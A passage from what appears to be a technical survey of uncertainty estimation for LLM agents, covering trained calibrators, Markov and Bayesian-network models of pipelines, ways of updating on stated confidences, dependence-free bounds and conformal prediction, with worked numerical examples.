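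RUPA's AUROC averaged 0.71 across the six models, compared with 0.67 for TRACER and 0.66 for UProp. It did worse in some individual comparisons, such as GPT-OSS-120B on τ²-bench, where it scored 0.58 and UProp scored 0.72. The links seem to carry information, since replacing them with random ones for MiniMax-M2.7 reduced the AUROC from 0.72 to 0.68, about the same as the score without links.

TRACER and RUPA resemble certainty factors more closely than the other methods do. Their designers attach numbers to kinds of evidence and combine them with a fixed formula, without a model of how the steps determine the outcome. Nobody can check RUPA's 0.95 for repetition directly, because no frequency in the data corresponds to it, but a wrong value might make the ranking worse. SAUP has the same weakness, although its trained version learns its weights from labelled runs.

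### Calibrators trained on whole runs

With enough past runs, a developer can fit a formula to their outcomes. Holistic Trajectory Calibration (HTC), proposed by Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, turns the token probabilities of a run into 48 features. These include the uncertainty of the first and last steps, how confidence changes between steps, how much it varies within a step, and the number of steps. HTC then applies logistic regression:

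log-odds of success = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₄₈x₄₈

The output is a probability, and each weight says how much a feature changes the log-odds when the others stay the same. The regression fits all the weights together, so two features that carry the same information share the credit. MYCIN's pooling formula would have counted that information twice. One version of HTC keeps all 48 features, and another drops most of them to avoid overfitting. The table compares the smaller version with simpler measures on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, and on Humanity's Last Exam (HLE):

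| Method | GPQA: ECE | GPQA: AUROC | HLE: ECE | HLE: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.454 | 0.593 | 0.656 | 0.614 |
| Token probability, last step | 0.424 | 0.614 | 0.686 | 0.604 |
| The same, after temperature scaling | 0.139 | 0.610 | 0.436 | 0.628 |
| HTC | 0.102 | 0.706 | 0.031 | 0.644 |

On HLE, HTC is much better calibrated than the other methods but only slightly better at separating successes from failures. Temperature scaling fits a single number and normally can't move a confidence from above 50% to below it, which probably explains its poor result on questions that agents mostly get wrong. HTC's constant b can lower every estimate, but a much simpler correction could do the same.

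The probabilities can also become inaccurate on new tasks even when the ranking stays about as good. When Zhang and colleagues trained HTC on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions, and applied it to HLE, its AUROC was 0.645, about the same as with training on HLE itself. But its ECE rose from 0.031 to 0.504. A version trained on seven datasets was better calibrated on GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, with an ECE of 0.118. But its Brier score was 0.245, barely better than the 0.25 from always answering 50%. A trained calibrator therefore needs labelled runs from the kind of task people will use it for.

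### Markov models of an agent's states

A Markov model describes a run as moves between a few states, such as planning, calling a tool or handling an error, until the run ends in success or failure. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) groups the steps of recorded runs into states and counts how often each state follows another.

Take an agent with two states. From "working", it succeeds with probability 0.2, keeps working with probability 0.7 and hits an error with probability 0.1. From "error", it returns to work half the time and fails the other half. If s is the chance of eventual success from "working", the chance from "error" is 0.5s, so:

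s = 0.2 + 0.7s + 0.1 × 0.5s

The solution is s = 0.80, and the chance of success after an error is 0.40. With more states, the same equations in matrix form are s = (I − Q)⁻¹r, where Q holds the probabilities of moving between unfinished states and r holds the probabilities of succeeding directly from each. Unlike a score, the model also gives the chance of succeeding within a set number of steps, which is 75% for ten steps. It allows for recovery, which the product rule does not, so it can be used to estimate the effect of better error handling. If the recovery rate rose from 50% to 80%, the agent's chance of eventual success would rise to 91%.

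The model assumes that the next state depends only on the current one. This is false if tasks differ in difficulty. A run still working after 30 steps is probably on a hard task, yet the model gives it the same 80% as a run that has just started. The paper includes two checks that can reject the model. One tests whether the previous state, in addition to the current one, helps to predict the next, and the other compares predicted and observed times to success. In 15 simulated sets of runs where the next state also depended on earlier ones, the check on states detected the problem in all 15 and the check on times in none.

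The model's output is a true probability if its assumptions hold, but the evidence so far comes from simulations. In simulated runs based on seven agent frameworks, the predicted chance of success by any given step was within 0.053 of the share of runs that had succeeded by then. The paper leaves tests on real benchmark runs for later.

### From a score to an action

Even an accurate probability of failure doesn't say what to do about it. Lin and colleagues argue that an agent also needs to know whether acting now would change the outcome, which they call the "intervention advantage". One can define the gain from an intervention, such as stopping, checking or asking the user, as:

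gain = expected value if the agent intervenes now − expected value if it continues

Suppose a correct answer is worth 10 points, a wrong one costs 20, stopping without an answer is worth 0, and asking or checking costs 1. A run with a 40% risk of failure has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 if the agent continues. If the right intervention would raise the chance of success to 95%, its expected value is 9.5 − 1 − 1 = 7.5, a gain of 9.5. The best action depends on where the 40% risk comes from:

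| Source of the risk | Gain from asking | Gain from checking | Gain from stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's request is ambiguous | 9.5 | −1 | 2 |
| The agent may have misread a table | −1 | 9.5 | 2 |
| No source has a reliable figure | −1 | −1 | 2 |

You can't choose between these actions using a score that gives all three runs the same 40%. The calculation also keeps the probability of a mistake separate from how bad the mistake would be, whereas MYCIN's experts often combined the two in one certainty factor.

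Ma and colleagues tested a simple way to use a risk score during a run. At each step, the agent sampled several actions and took the one with the lowest RUPA risk score. On a benchmark of computer-terminal tasks, Qwen3.5-27B succeeded 21.3% of the time with this method, compared with 10.5% when it chose at random and 14.1% when it chose by token entropy. On GAIA the gain was smaller, from 26.1% to 29.7%. A score can improve decisions even if it isn't a probability, provided that all the options take about the same time and money.

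To decide when to ask the user for clarification, an agent needs to know whether its doubt is about the request. Matsnev's agents give their doubt about the request as a separate number and ask for clarification whenever it passes a threshold. Half the tasks in two benchmarks, one on shopping and one on household chores, left out details that the agent needed. Matsnev measured F1, which is high only if an agent asks about most of the incomplete requests and few of the complete ones.

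On the household tasks, agents that stated separate numbers had an average F1 over five models that was 73% higher than agents that stated a single confidence, and 36% higher than agents that stated a single confidence and kept their earlier ones in memory. The separate numbers gave the best F1 for all five models on the shopping tasks and for four of the five on the household tasks. F1 measures whether the agent asked at the right times. It doesn't measure how much the user's answer improved the result or whether the question was worth the interruption, and a developer would need to measure both to set the threshold by the gain from asking.

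## Probability models of an agent pipeline

A developer can model an agent's run as one joint distribution by building a belief network with a variable for whether each stage's result is right. The network can also include signals for each stage, such as a stated confidence or the result of a check. During a run, the developer sees only these signals and uses them to infer which results are right.

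Take the agent that looked up a city's water use. A small network for it could have two hidden variables, D for "it found the right document" and A for "its answer is correct". The signals are S, its stated confidence in the document, and C, a check of whether the answer is in the usual range for similar cities. Arrows run from D to A and S, and from A to C:

P(D, A, S, C) = P(D) × P(A|D) × P(S|D) × P(C|A)

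Suppose past runs show that the agent finds the right document 60% of the time. Its answer is correct in 90% of runs with the right document and 10% of runs with the wrong one. It states "90%" for 70% of right documents and 40% of wrong ones. The check passes 95% of correct answers and 50% of wrong ones. These seven numbers give:

| What the developer has seen | Right document | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
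| Nothing | 60% | 58% |
| The agent states 90% | 72% | 68% |
| The agent states 90% and the check passes | 81% | 80% |
| The agent states 90% and the check fails | 35% | 17% |

The failed check lowers belief in the document as well as the answer, although it examined only the answer. The agent should therefore look for another document before it rereads the table. The product rule can't revise belief in the document this way, because it only passes doubt from earlier steps to later ones.

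### A stated confidence as evidence

In this network, the agent's "90%" matters only because the agent states it more often when it is right:

likelihood ratio = 0.7 / 0.4 = 1.75

The prior odds of 1.5 become 2.625, a probability of 72%. If the agent states any lower number, the likelihood ratio is 0.3/0.6 = 0.5 and the probability falls to 43%.

Words work the same way. If an agent writes "likely" with 30% of its right answers and 45% of its wrong ones, the word is evidence against the answer, despite its usual meaning. *IDEA* (2026) instead learns from data which number each of a model's phrases stands for.

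A calibrator that relabels "90%" as "72%" gives the same result as the likelihood ratio on tasks like those it was trained on. On harder tasks, where the agent finds the right document only 30% of the time, the likelihood ratio gives 43%, but the calibrator still gives 72%. The likelihood ratio is the better choice only if the agent still outputs "90%" for 70% of right documents and 40% of wrong ones, which a developer would have to check.

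If the developer asks the same question again and gets "90%" again, multiplying by 1.75 a second time would raise the probability to 82%. But if the agent always repeats itself, the second answer adds no evidence, and the network needs an arrow from the first statement to the second.

### Adopting a number or weighing it

A receiver can also adopt a stated number as its new belief. Jeffrey's rule, named after the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, does this and then adjusts everything that depends on the claim. If e is the claim, r the reported probability and h a hypothesis that depends on e:

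new P(h) = r × P(h|e) + (1 − r) × P(h|not e)

Pearl's method of virtual evidence treats the report as a signal with a likelihood ratio and combines it with the prior. This can give a very different answer from Jeffrey's rule. *The Mathematics of Changing one's Mind* (Jacobs, 2018) shows the difference with a medical test. A disease affects 1% of people, and the test is positive for 90% of those who have it and 5% of those who don't. Someone reads the result in poor light and is 80% sure it is positive. The probability of disease is then 12% by Jeffrey's rule and 3% by Pearl's method.

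The difference arises because only about 6% of all tests are positive. Pearl's method treats "80% sure" as a likelihood ratio of 4, which raises the probability of a positive result from 6% to 20%. Jeffrey's rule sets that probability to 80%, which would take a likelihood ratio of about 64. Jeffrey's rule is reasonable if the reader had already allowed for the rarity of positive results, but not if "80%" describes only how the result looked.

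For the water agent's document, with its prior of 60%, a receiver could take "90%" in three ways:

| How the receiver uses "90%" | New probability |
|---|---|
| Adopts it (Jeffrey's rule) | 90% |
| Takes it at face value as odds of 9 to 1 (virtual evidence) | 93% |
| Uses the measured ratio of 1.75 (virtual evidence) | 72% |

Virtual evidence is therefore no protection against overconfidence unless someone has measured the ratio.

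The methods also differ when several reports arrive. If one agent reports 80% for a claim and another then reports 60%, Jeffrey's rule leaves the belief at 60%, or at 80% if the order is reversed. Pearl's method of virtual evidence treats the reports as likelihood ratios of 4 and 1.5, which multiply to 6 in either order. A report of 50% changes nothing under Pearl's method but resets the belief to 50% under Jeffrey's rule.

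In *Soft Evidential Update for Probabilistic Multiagent Systems*, Valtorta, Kim and Vomlel (2001) have an agent adopt another agent's probability when nothing the receiver knows or later learns could improve it. Each shared variable in their system has one agent with authority over it, and the other agents treat their own beliefs about the variable as guesses to be replaced by that agent's. They consider virtual evidence suitable when the receiver may know something relevant. A receiver can also model the sender's reliability. In their example, a farmer gets a cow's pregnancy test results from two experts, and keeps separate variables for what the experts report and what the farmer believes.

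The wording of a report can also help in choosing how to update on it. Munk, Mead and Wood (2022), in *Uncertain Evidence in Probabilistic Models and Stochastic Simulators*, recommend Jeffrey's rule for a statement about how probable a claim is, and virtual evidence for a statement about how well the claim explains what the sender saw. They warn that Jeffrey's rule can conflict with the receiver's own model. For instance, if that model gives a claim a probability of zero, no evidence could have raised it to the 80% a sender reports.

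Language-model agents rarely meet Valtorta and colleagues' condition. A sub-agent that read one web page usually hasn't seen the user's earlier messages or the other agents' findings, and its confidence may be badly calibrated. In that case, the confidence it reports is better used as a signal.

### A network for retrieval agents

*Bayesian Uncertainty Propagation for Agentic RAG Pipelines* (Donaldson, Walker and colleagues, 2026) presents a belief network for agents that answer questions by searching Wikipedia. Each agent has a planner, an evaluator that judges whether the evidence is sufficient, and a generator that writes the answer.

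For the planner and evaluator, the signal is "semantic divergence". The system samples each stage's output ten times by default and measures how much the samples differ in meaning from the output it used. For the generator, the signal is P(True), the model's probability that its own answer is correct. These signals set the probability that each stage is OK, and a stage counts as failed if its uncertainty exceeds 0.5.

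A fourth node, Overall, depends on all three stages. Its table gives a probability of 1 that Overall is OK if every stage is OK, and 0 otherwise. Donaldson and colleagues call this an OR gate, because any one failure is enough for Overall to fail. If the stages are independent, the gate gives the same result as the product rule, so three stages that each have an 80% chance of being OK give Overall a 51% chance.

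They tested the network on 200 random questions from each of two datasets, with two small, older models. For comparison they included AUROC scores for UProp, the method that splits doubt into new and inherited parts:

| Questions and model | Planner | Evaluator | Generator | Network | UProp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA, GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| StrategyQA, GPT-4.1 Nano | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
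| HotpotQA, GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| HotpotQA, GPT-4.1 Nano | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.72 |

On StrategyQA, the planner's and evaluator's signals were worse than random, and including them made the network worse than the generator alone. On HotpotQA, the network beat the generator by only 0.01 or 0.02 on 200 questions, which could easily be chance.

They also measured calibration, and the AUARC, which is the average accuracy as the system declines to answer more and more of the questions it is least sure about:

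| Questions and model | ECE: generator | ECE: network | Brier: generator | Brier: network | AUARC: generator | AUARC: network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA, GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.370 | 0.481 | 0.391 | 0.483 | 0.639 | 0.595 |
| StrategyQA, GPT-4.1 Nano | 0.423 | 0.494 | 0.425 | 0.482 | 0.683 | 0.676 |
| HotpotQA, GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.250 | 0.138 | 0.278 | 0.202 | 0.415 | 0.425 |
| HotpotQA, GPT-4.1 Nano | 0.274 | 0.112 | 0.280 | 0.179 | 0.367 | 0.386 |

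Donaldson and colleagues conclude that propagating uncertainty works best on questions that need several steps of reasoning, because uncertainty accumulates over the steps. A simpler explanation for the calibration results is that the gate lowers every estimate, which helps where the agents are usually wrong, as on HotpotQA, and hurts where they are more often right.

The zeros in the gate's table probably made the results worse too. StrategyQA's questions have yes-or-no answers, so an agent with a bad plan can still guess right. If all three stages are OK in 30% of runs and the agent is right half the time in the rest, it answers 65% of questions correctly, but the gate predicts only 30%. Donaldson and colleagues suggest using a noisy-OR with weights learned from data, so that an unreliable stage counts for less, and correcting the generator's signal separately. Both would need labelled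 runs. The network they tested has the form of a probability model, but its table was assumed rather than estimated from data.

### A network for insurance agents

*Runtime Uncertainty Monitoring for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems Using Bayesian Networks* (Custers and Aslansefat, 2026) applies a similar network to agents that predict insurance claims. Separate agents prepare the data, fit a model, review the work and explain the result. A function fitted to validation runs converts each agent's token probabilities into a probability of success. The final gate is softer than the one Donaldson and colleagues used, giving the workflow a 0.99 probability of success if all three of its parent stages succeed and 0.01 otherwise.

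With Llama 3.1 8B, most stages had a certainty of around 80%, and the whole workflow had a certainty of 55%. Multiplying the average certainties of the modelling, reviewing and explanation agents gives 57%, so here too the network adds little beyond the product rule.

Custers and Aslansefat ran each of three small models ten times on the original data. They then altered the data in 20 ways, for example by deleting values or shifting the population:

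| Model | Runs that succeeded | Certainty, original data | Certainty, altered data | Alterations detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 80% | 73% | 73% | 45% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90% | 55% | 56% | 65% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 80% | 60% | 58% | 90% |

The network's certainty hardly changed when the data were faulty, and the model with the highest certainty detected the fewest faults. An agent can write text with high token probabilities even when the data it describes are bad. A better network would need a signal that responds to the data, such as a check for missing values. Custers and Aslansefat describe the network as a monitor of uncertainty, not as proof that the output is correct.

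### A Bayesian controller

Theodore Papamarkou and colleagues argue in *Position: Agentic AI orchestration should be Bayes-consistent* (2026) that language models need not follow Bayes' rule, but the software that directs them should make decisions consistent with it. This software keeps a probability for something that matters to the task, such as whether a piece of code will pass its tests, and updates it with each message from an agent or tool. It requests another message only if the expected benefit exceeds the cost.

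The water agent's check shows how to compute that benefit. A correct answer is again worth 10 points, a wrong one −20 and no answer 0. After the agent states 90%, its answer has a 68% chance of being correct, so publishing it without the check has an expected value of about 0.4 points. If the controller publishes only when the check passes, the expected value rises to 3.2 points. The check is therefore worth running if the penalty for running it is less than 2.8 points.

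To update its belief, the controller needs to know what a message implies. Papamarkou and colleagues propose fitting this to past tasks. For a yes-or-no outcome, their rule is:

new odds = old odds × (likelihood ratio)^α

The exponent α weights the agent's evidence by its reliability, and a value below 1 weakens that evidence. Suppose 60% of all code passes its tests, but 80% of the code that a reviewing agent approves passes. An approval then raises the odds of passing from 1.5 to 4, which is a likelihood ratio of 4/1.5 = 2.67. With α = 1, one approval raises the probability to 80% and two raise it to 91%. If the second reviewer is a copy that always agrees with the first, the probability after two approvals should still be 80%. Setting α to 0.5 achieves that but gives only 71% after a single approval, so no fixed α is right for both one approval and two copies of it.

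Papamarkou and colleagues suggest basing the weights on each agent's total prediction loss on past tasks. That would favour accurate agents but wouldn't detect copies, since two copies of an accurate model would both get high weights. An agent would also lose weight just by being used more often, unless the developer averages the loss instead of totalling it. Papamarkou and colleagues do recommend modelling dependence explicitly, for example with a variable for the errors that repeated messages from one agent share.

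One objection they discuss is that prompts and fixed workflows already direct agents well. They concede that this is often true of short, low-stakes tasks, and that there is little evidence that a lack of probabilities holds such systems back. They expect the need for a Bayesian controller to grow as runs get longer and mistakes more serious. Another objection is that reinforcement learning and worst-case planning can choose actions without any explicit belief. They answer that an explicit belief makes it easier to decide whether more information is worth gathering and when to hand a task to a person.

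The hardest objection is that nobody knows in advance how probable a given paragraph of advice is if the code works and if it doesn't, so the controller may only move the problem of measuring uncertainty elsewhere. Papamarkou and colleagues reply that developers can learn these probabilities from logged outcomes, keep recalibrating them, and weaken the updates when the estimates seem unreliable. That is a good answer for code, where tests readily supply outcomes, but a weaker one for research reports. They also propose looking only one step ahead, because computing the full value of information over many future steps is infeasible. They present their designs as starting points and report no experiments, so it is not yet known whether such a controller beats a well-written prompt.

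### Carrying samples forward

A developer can also avoid writing probability tables by running the later steps on several upstream answers. In its near tie, the water agent gave weights of 0.36 to water supplied, 0.34 to water billed to all customers and 0.30 to water billed to households. Suppose the city bills only households, so the last two meanings give the same figure. An agent that passes on only its top choice reports the water supplied. If it instead samples a meaning for each run in proportion to the weights, about 64% of the runs will report the water billed.

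Each sample keeps its upstream choice through all the later steps, so this method preserves the dependence between steps that the product rule ignores. In 2006 Jenny Finkel, Christopher Manning and Andrew Ng applied it to language-processing pipelines, in which one program analyses a sentence's grammar and another uses that analysis. They treated the pipeline as a belief network and used sampling to find the most likely final output.

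Dohan, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Language Model Cascades*, extended this view to chains of language-model calls. They describe a chain as a probabilistic program, meaning ordinary code that can also draw random values and condition on observations. The random values here are pieces of text. If a model writes out a line of reasoning before it answers, then:

P(answer | question) = sum over all reasonings of P(answer | reasoning, question) × P(reasoning | question)

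A program cannot sum over every possible text, so it either uses one chain of reasoning or samples several and takes the most common answer. Dohan and colleagues tested the framework on a guessing game between two copies of a model. They sampled 50 conversations for each concept, and the model solved 29% of the tasks.

When evidence arrives later, the program has to update the weights it gave each meaning. Suppose the user's next message is three times as likely if they meant water supplied as if they meant water billed. The weight on water supplied then rises from 36% to 63%, and the weight on water billed falls from 64% to 37%. A program can make this update by weighting each sample by how well it fits the evidence, or by discarding samples that don't fit. Dohan and colleagues tried only discarding, and they name efficient inference as the main technical challenge.

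Newer systems are designed to use less computation on poor samples. In *Self-Steering Language Models* (2025), one model writes a program that keeps several partial answers in parallel and shifts computing power to those with high scores. *Probabilistic Programs of Thought* (2026) replaces many generated programs with one that contains random choices. A program with ten yes-or-no choices, for example, can represent 1,024 programs. The method in *Uncertainty Quantification for Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning* (2025) generates the most likely run of a retrieval agent, perturbs its actions to get other runs, and bases confidence on how often the answers agree. Because the method changes the runs deliberately, this agreement measures how robust the answer is, not its probability under the original agent.

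Sampling still takes a lot of computation. With 20 samples, an estimate of 64% has a standard error of 11 percentage points, and reducing that to one point takes about 2,300 samples. For an agent that averages 28 steps, even 20 samples take about 560 steps. Custers and Aslansefat mention this computation as a drawback of sampling and present their network as an alternative. A developer who knows which step is doubtful can use fewer runs by branching only there. The water agent needs three runs, one for each meaning, provided that its later steps are reliable.

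### Loops and changing graphs

An agent chooses each step as it goes, so nobody can draw its full graph in advance. Donaldson and colleagues, like Custers and Aslansefat, simplify the problem by leaving out loops. If an evaluator sends work back for another attempt, they include in the graph only the version the evaluator finally accepts.

A network that contains only the accepted attempt discards useful evidence from the rejected ones. Suppose an evaluator accepts 95% of right results and 30% of wrong ones. Half the tasks are easy, and the agent gets them right on 90% of attempts. The other half are hard, and it gets them right on 30%. A result accepted on the first attempt is right 83% of the time. A result accepted on the third attempt, after two rejections, is right only 61% of the time, because a task with two rejections is more likely to be hard. The network would give 83% in both cases.

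A developer can repair this by adding a node for each attempt and one for the task's difficulty. Probabilistic programs handle such cases more naturally because their code can contain loops and the number of variables can differ between runs. They still need someone to estimate the probabilities of the evaluator's mistakes.

### Open-ended answers

Giving a variable only the values "correct" and "wrong" is convenient, but it leaves out how many different wrong answers are possible. Suppose two agents are each right 70% of the time, independently. If they give the same answer to a yes-or-no question, that answer is right 84% of the time. If the question asks for a number, and two wrong agents give the same number only 5% of the time, an answer they agree on is right 99% of the time. The network must therefore include the probability that two wrong agents agree, which depends on the question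 and on how often the agents make the same mistakes.

A developer can instead have the model list possible answers and score them. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) does this in a game of guessing an animal from yes-or-no questions. It scores each candidate animal by the model's probability that the animal fits every answer so far. It then drops candidates that score below 0.2 and rescales the rest to add up to 100%. For example, scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 become 50%, 33% and 17%. An animal that the model never listed gets a probability of zero, even if it fits the answers well.

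### Scarce labels

Estimating the likelihood ratio of 1.75 required knowing which of the agent's documents were right. With 100 labelled runs, 60 of them right, the 95% interval for that ratio is about 1.2 to 2.6. Even with one signal at one stage, the updated probability could then be anywhere from 63% to 80%.

Labels for intermediate stages are especially hard to get, because a plan may have no single right version. *PropUQ-MAS* (2026) adds risk inherited from other agents to each agent's own uncertainty. Most pipelines don't allow the benefit to be measured at intermediate steps, but this paper could measure it because every agent in its test produced a complete answer. The method's AUROC at those steps was 6% higher, in relative terms, than that of methods that assessed each agent alone.

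Developers without labels could ask a language model for the likelihoods. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) makes a separate call for each possible outcome, asking how typical an observation would be if that outcome were true, and then applies Bayes' rule. It describes typicality as a more natural question for a language model than probability. The paper also weakens the updates with an exponent to avoid counting related evidence twice. It reports results on the same sample it used to pick the best exponent, so those results are exploratory.

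### Incoherent probabilities

A model's numbers may also contradict one another. It might give a claim a prior of 60%, say that the evidence has a probability of 70% if the claim is true and 40% if it is false, and then state a posterior of 90%. The first three numbers imply a posterior of about 72%. *BASIL* (2025) tests models by asking for such numbers separately and checking them against Bayes' rule. Papamarkou and colleagues cite evidence that models' updates depart systematically from the rule when researchers manipulate a user's preferences. They also cite tests in which models' predictions broke the basic coherence condition that a forecaster can't expect its own forecast to rise or fall on average. Training and careful prompting can reduce these problems.

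A belief network would give 72% here, because it computes the posterior from the other three numbers. But the 90% might be closer to the truth if the model is more accurate about whole situations than about separate likelihoods. The developer needs labelled outcomes to decide which of the model's numbers to use. With them, the numbers don't need to be coherent, because the network can treat each one as a signal and learn how often it accompanies a right answer.

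## Limits that hold when the dependence is unknown

A belief network needs estimates of how an agent's steps depend on one another, and a discount on repeated reports needs an estimate of how much they overlap. When nobody can supply these estimates, each step's success rate still limits the chance that all the steps succeed, and some methods give guarantees without modelling the dependence.

### The range for a whole run

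Suppose each of twenty steps succeeds in 98% of runs and fails in 2%. The failures do the most damage if no two of them ever fall in the same run. Then 20 × 2% = 40% of runs contain a failure, and only 60% are free of errors. They do the least damage if all twenty steps fail in the same 2% of runs, which leaves 98% free of errors. Every other pattern of dependence gives a figure in between. These limits are the Fréchet bounds, named after the mathematician Maurice Fréchet:

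1 − (sum of the failure rates) ≤ P(all steps succeed) ≤ lowest success rate

If the left side is negative, the lower bound is zero. The product rule gives 0.98²⁰ = 0.67, which is one of the possible values between 0.60 and 0.98. If each step instead succeeds 95% of the time, the failure rates add up to 100% and the lower bound is zero, because every run could contain exactly one failure.

For conditions joined by "and", MYCIN used the minimum, which is the highest possible probability that all of them hold, given their individual probabilities. For "or", it used the maximum, which is the lowest possible probability that at least one holds. In Adams's example of two hypotheses that exclude each other, the true probability was the lowest possible for "and" and the highest possible for "or".

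The lower bound comes from the union bound, which states that the chance of at least one failure is at most the sum of the failure rates. It holds however the failures depend on each other, but it becomes useless once the sum reaches 1, which happens after 50 steps at a failure rate of 2% or 1,000 steps at 0.1%. To guarantee that 90% of 28-step runs are free of errors, a developer would need an average failure rate of at most about 0.36% per step.

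Li (2026), in *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents*, proves a better limit for cases where more is known. If each step fails at most 5% of the time after all earlier steps have succeeded, the chain rule guarantees that at least 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, of twenty-step runs are free of errors, whereas the union bound guarantees nothing.

Knowing how often pairs of steps fail together also helps, but this information is easy to misuse. Suppose three steps each fail in 10% of runs, and each pair fails together in 5%. Adding the failure rates and subtracting the three overlaps gives 15%, which is right only if the three steps never all fail in the same run. If every joint failure involves all three, 20% of runs contain a failure. Li's safe version subtracts overlaps only for pairs that connect the steps without forming a loop. In this example, it subtracts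 two of the three overlaps, which gives 20%.

All of these limits can fail when their inputs are wrong. In Lin and colleagues' four-question mathematics chains, the stated confidences give a lower bound of about 0.83, roughly twice the share of chains that succeeded. Measured step accuracy gives a range from 0.13 to 0.78, which contains the actual success rate. An agent that repairs its mistakes can also finish more tasks than the upper bound allows.

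### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction produces a set of possible answers that contains the right one at a chosen rate. It requires past cases with known answers, but not well-calibrated confidences.

Suppose the developer of the water agent has 99 past questions and knows which meaning of "water use" each user intended. The developer scores each question as 1 minus the weight the model gave to the right meaning, so a high score means the model did badly. The developer then sorts the scores and takes the 90th smallest, say 0.75. For a new question, the agent keeps every meaning with a score of at most 0.75, which is a weight of at least 0.25. It keeps one meaning if the weights are 0.95, 0.03 and 0.02, and all three if they are 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30.

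The guarantee follows from counting ranks, as *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) shows for agents whose inner workings are hidden. The right meaning of the new question also has a score, which makes 100 in all. If the new question is comparable with the old ones, this score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, in which case the set contains the right meaning.

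"Comparable" here means exchangeable, which means that every ordering of the old and new cases is equally probable. The guarantee holds even if the model is overconfident, because its past mistakes get high scores, which raise the threshold and make the sets larger.

The chosen rate is an average over all cases. If a fifth of the questions are hard, a method could reach 90% by including the right answer for every easy question and only half of the hard ones.

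### From a guarantee per step to one for the run

If each of three steps produces a set of answers that contains the right one 90% of the time, all three sets will contain the right answer 73% of the time if the steps are independent. If the steps are dependent, that rate could be as low as 70%. With ten such steps, the guaranteed minimum is zero.

The usual remedy, called the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted error among the steps. For a 90% guarantee over twenty steps, each step may miss only 0.5% of the time. This requires larger sets and at least 199 past cases for each step. With fewer cases, even the highest past score is too low a threshold, so the set must include every possible answer.

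Kotte (2026), in *PASC*, avoids dividing the error. For each past case, the method takes the highest score at any stage and sets one threshold from these maximums. All the stages are below the threshold exactly when the highest score is, so the ordinary guarantee applies to the whole pipeline. Kotte tested the method on three stages that find names in news text, link them to a database and classify them:

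| Method | All stages covered, 80% target | All stages covered, 90% target |
|---|---|---|
| Separate guarantee for each stage | 65.7% | 86.5% |
| Bonferroni | 88.7% | 93.4% |
| PASC | 76.6% | 96.4% |

At the 90% target, the average set size was 1.083 for all three methods. With six synthetic stages, separate guarantees covered all the stages only 53% of the time.

These results are weaker evidence than they seem. PASC missed its 80% target. The first stage covered 90.2% of cases when Kotte shuffled the past and test sentences together but only 86.0% with the actual split, so the test sentences were probably harder. More seriously, the scores Kotte describes measure each model's confidence in its own first choice, not in the right answer. A sentence therefore counts as covered when confidence is high enough at every stage, even if the answers are wrong.

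PASC also needs the scores from every stage on the same cases. A developer who combines stages from different suppliers may have only a failure rate for each, which is the situation Li studies. In Li's test, one stage classified network traffic and another identified the type of attack. Averaged over six open models and two datasets, both stages' sets contained the right label in 92.7% of cases, against a target of 90%. The theory covers longer chains, but Li tested only these two stages.

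Li also measured how often at least one stage failed. With enough audited cases, this gave a limit 13.7% tighter than the Bonferroni correction, but with too few the limit was looser, because a small sample leaves a wide margin of error.

### Agents that search and reason

When an agent decides when to stop searching, each possible stopping point is another chance to miss the answer. Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Stopping for Multi-Turn LLM Reasoning*, divide the permitted error among up to three rounds of searching. At each round, the model samples 15 answers and stops early if they agree well enough. On five sets of questions, the method met its targets in nearly all cases.

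The sets were often too large to be useful. Averaged over targets from 75% to 95%, they held about two answers for GPT-4o mini on TriviaQA but 43 for Qwen3.5-9B on MuSiQue, whose questions combine several facts. A set may also contain the option "Can't Answer", which counts as correct if none of the sampled answers is right, so a 90% guarantee does not mean that the user will find the right answer in 90% of the sets.

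Some such option is unavoidable when answers are open-ended. *Set-Valued Prediction for Large Language Models with Feasibility-Aware Coverage Guarantees* (2026) points out that a set drawn from sampled answers can't contain the right one more often than the samples do. If the samples include it for only 70% of questions, no threshold can raise coverage to 90%. Retrieval imposes a similar limit. The guarantee in *Two-Sided Conformal Evidence Sets for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) covers the selection of evidence for and against a claim, but only if the search has found that evidence. It doesn't cover the answer the model then writes.

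For long answers, conformal methods can remove doubtful claims instead of listing alternatives. *Differentiable Conformal Training for LLM Reasoning Factuality* (2026) describes the basic procedure, which splits the answer into claims, gives each a risk score, and deletes those above a threshold set from past answers. This works for a biography, where the claims don't depend on each other. In a proof, it could delete a line but keep a later one that relied on it.

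*Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) arranges the claims in a graph and filters them so that those left still form a coherent argument. The guarantee applies to that argument as a whole. But the method requires knowing which claims rely on which, and *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026) objects that this information may be unavailable in practice.

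### Steps that depend on their own history

An agent's steps are not exchangeable. The twentieth step happens in a context the first nineteen created, and only in runs that last that long, so it isn't comparable with the second. Lin and colleagues conclude that applying conformal prediction separately at each step gives no guarantee for the whole run. They add that agents are harder to handle than ordinary data that change over time, because the agent's own actions cause the change.

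One approach is to treat each run as a single case. The steps within a run can then depend on one another in any way, as long as new runs are comparable with past ones. *Conformal Agent Error Attribution* (2026) applies this approach to failed runs. It finds a block of consecutive steps that contains the decisive error at a chosen rate, so that a program can return the agent to an earlier state.

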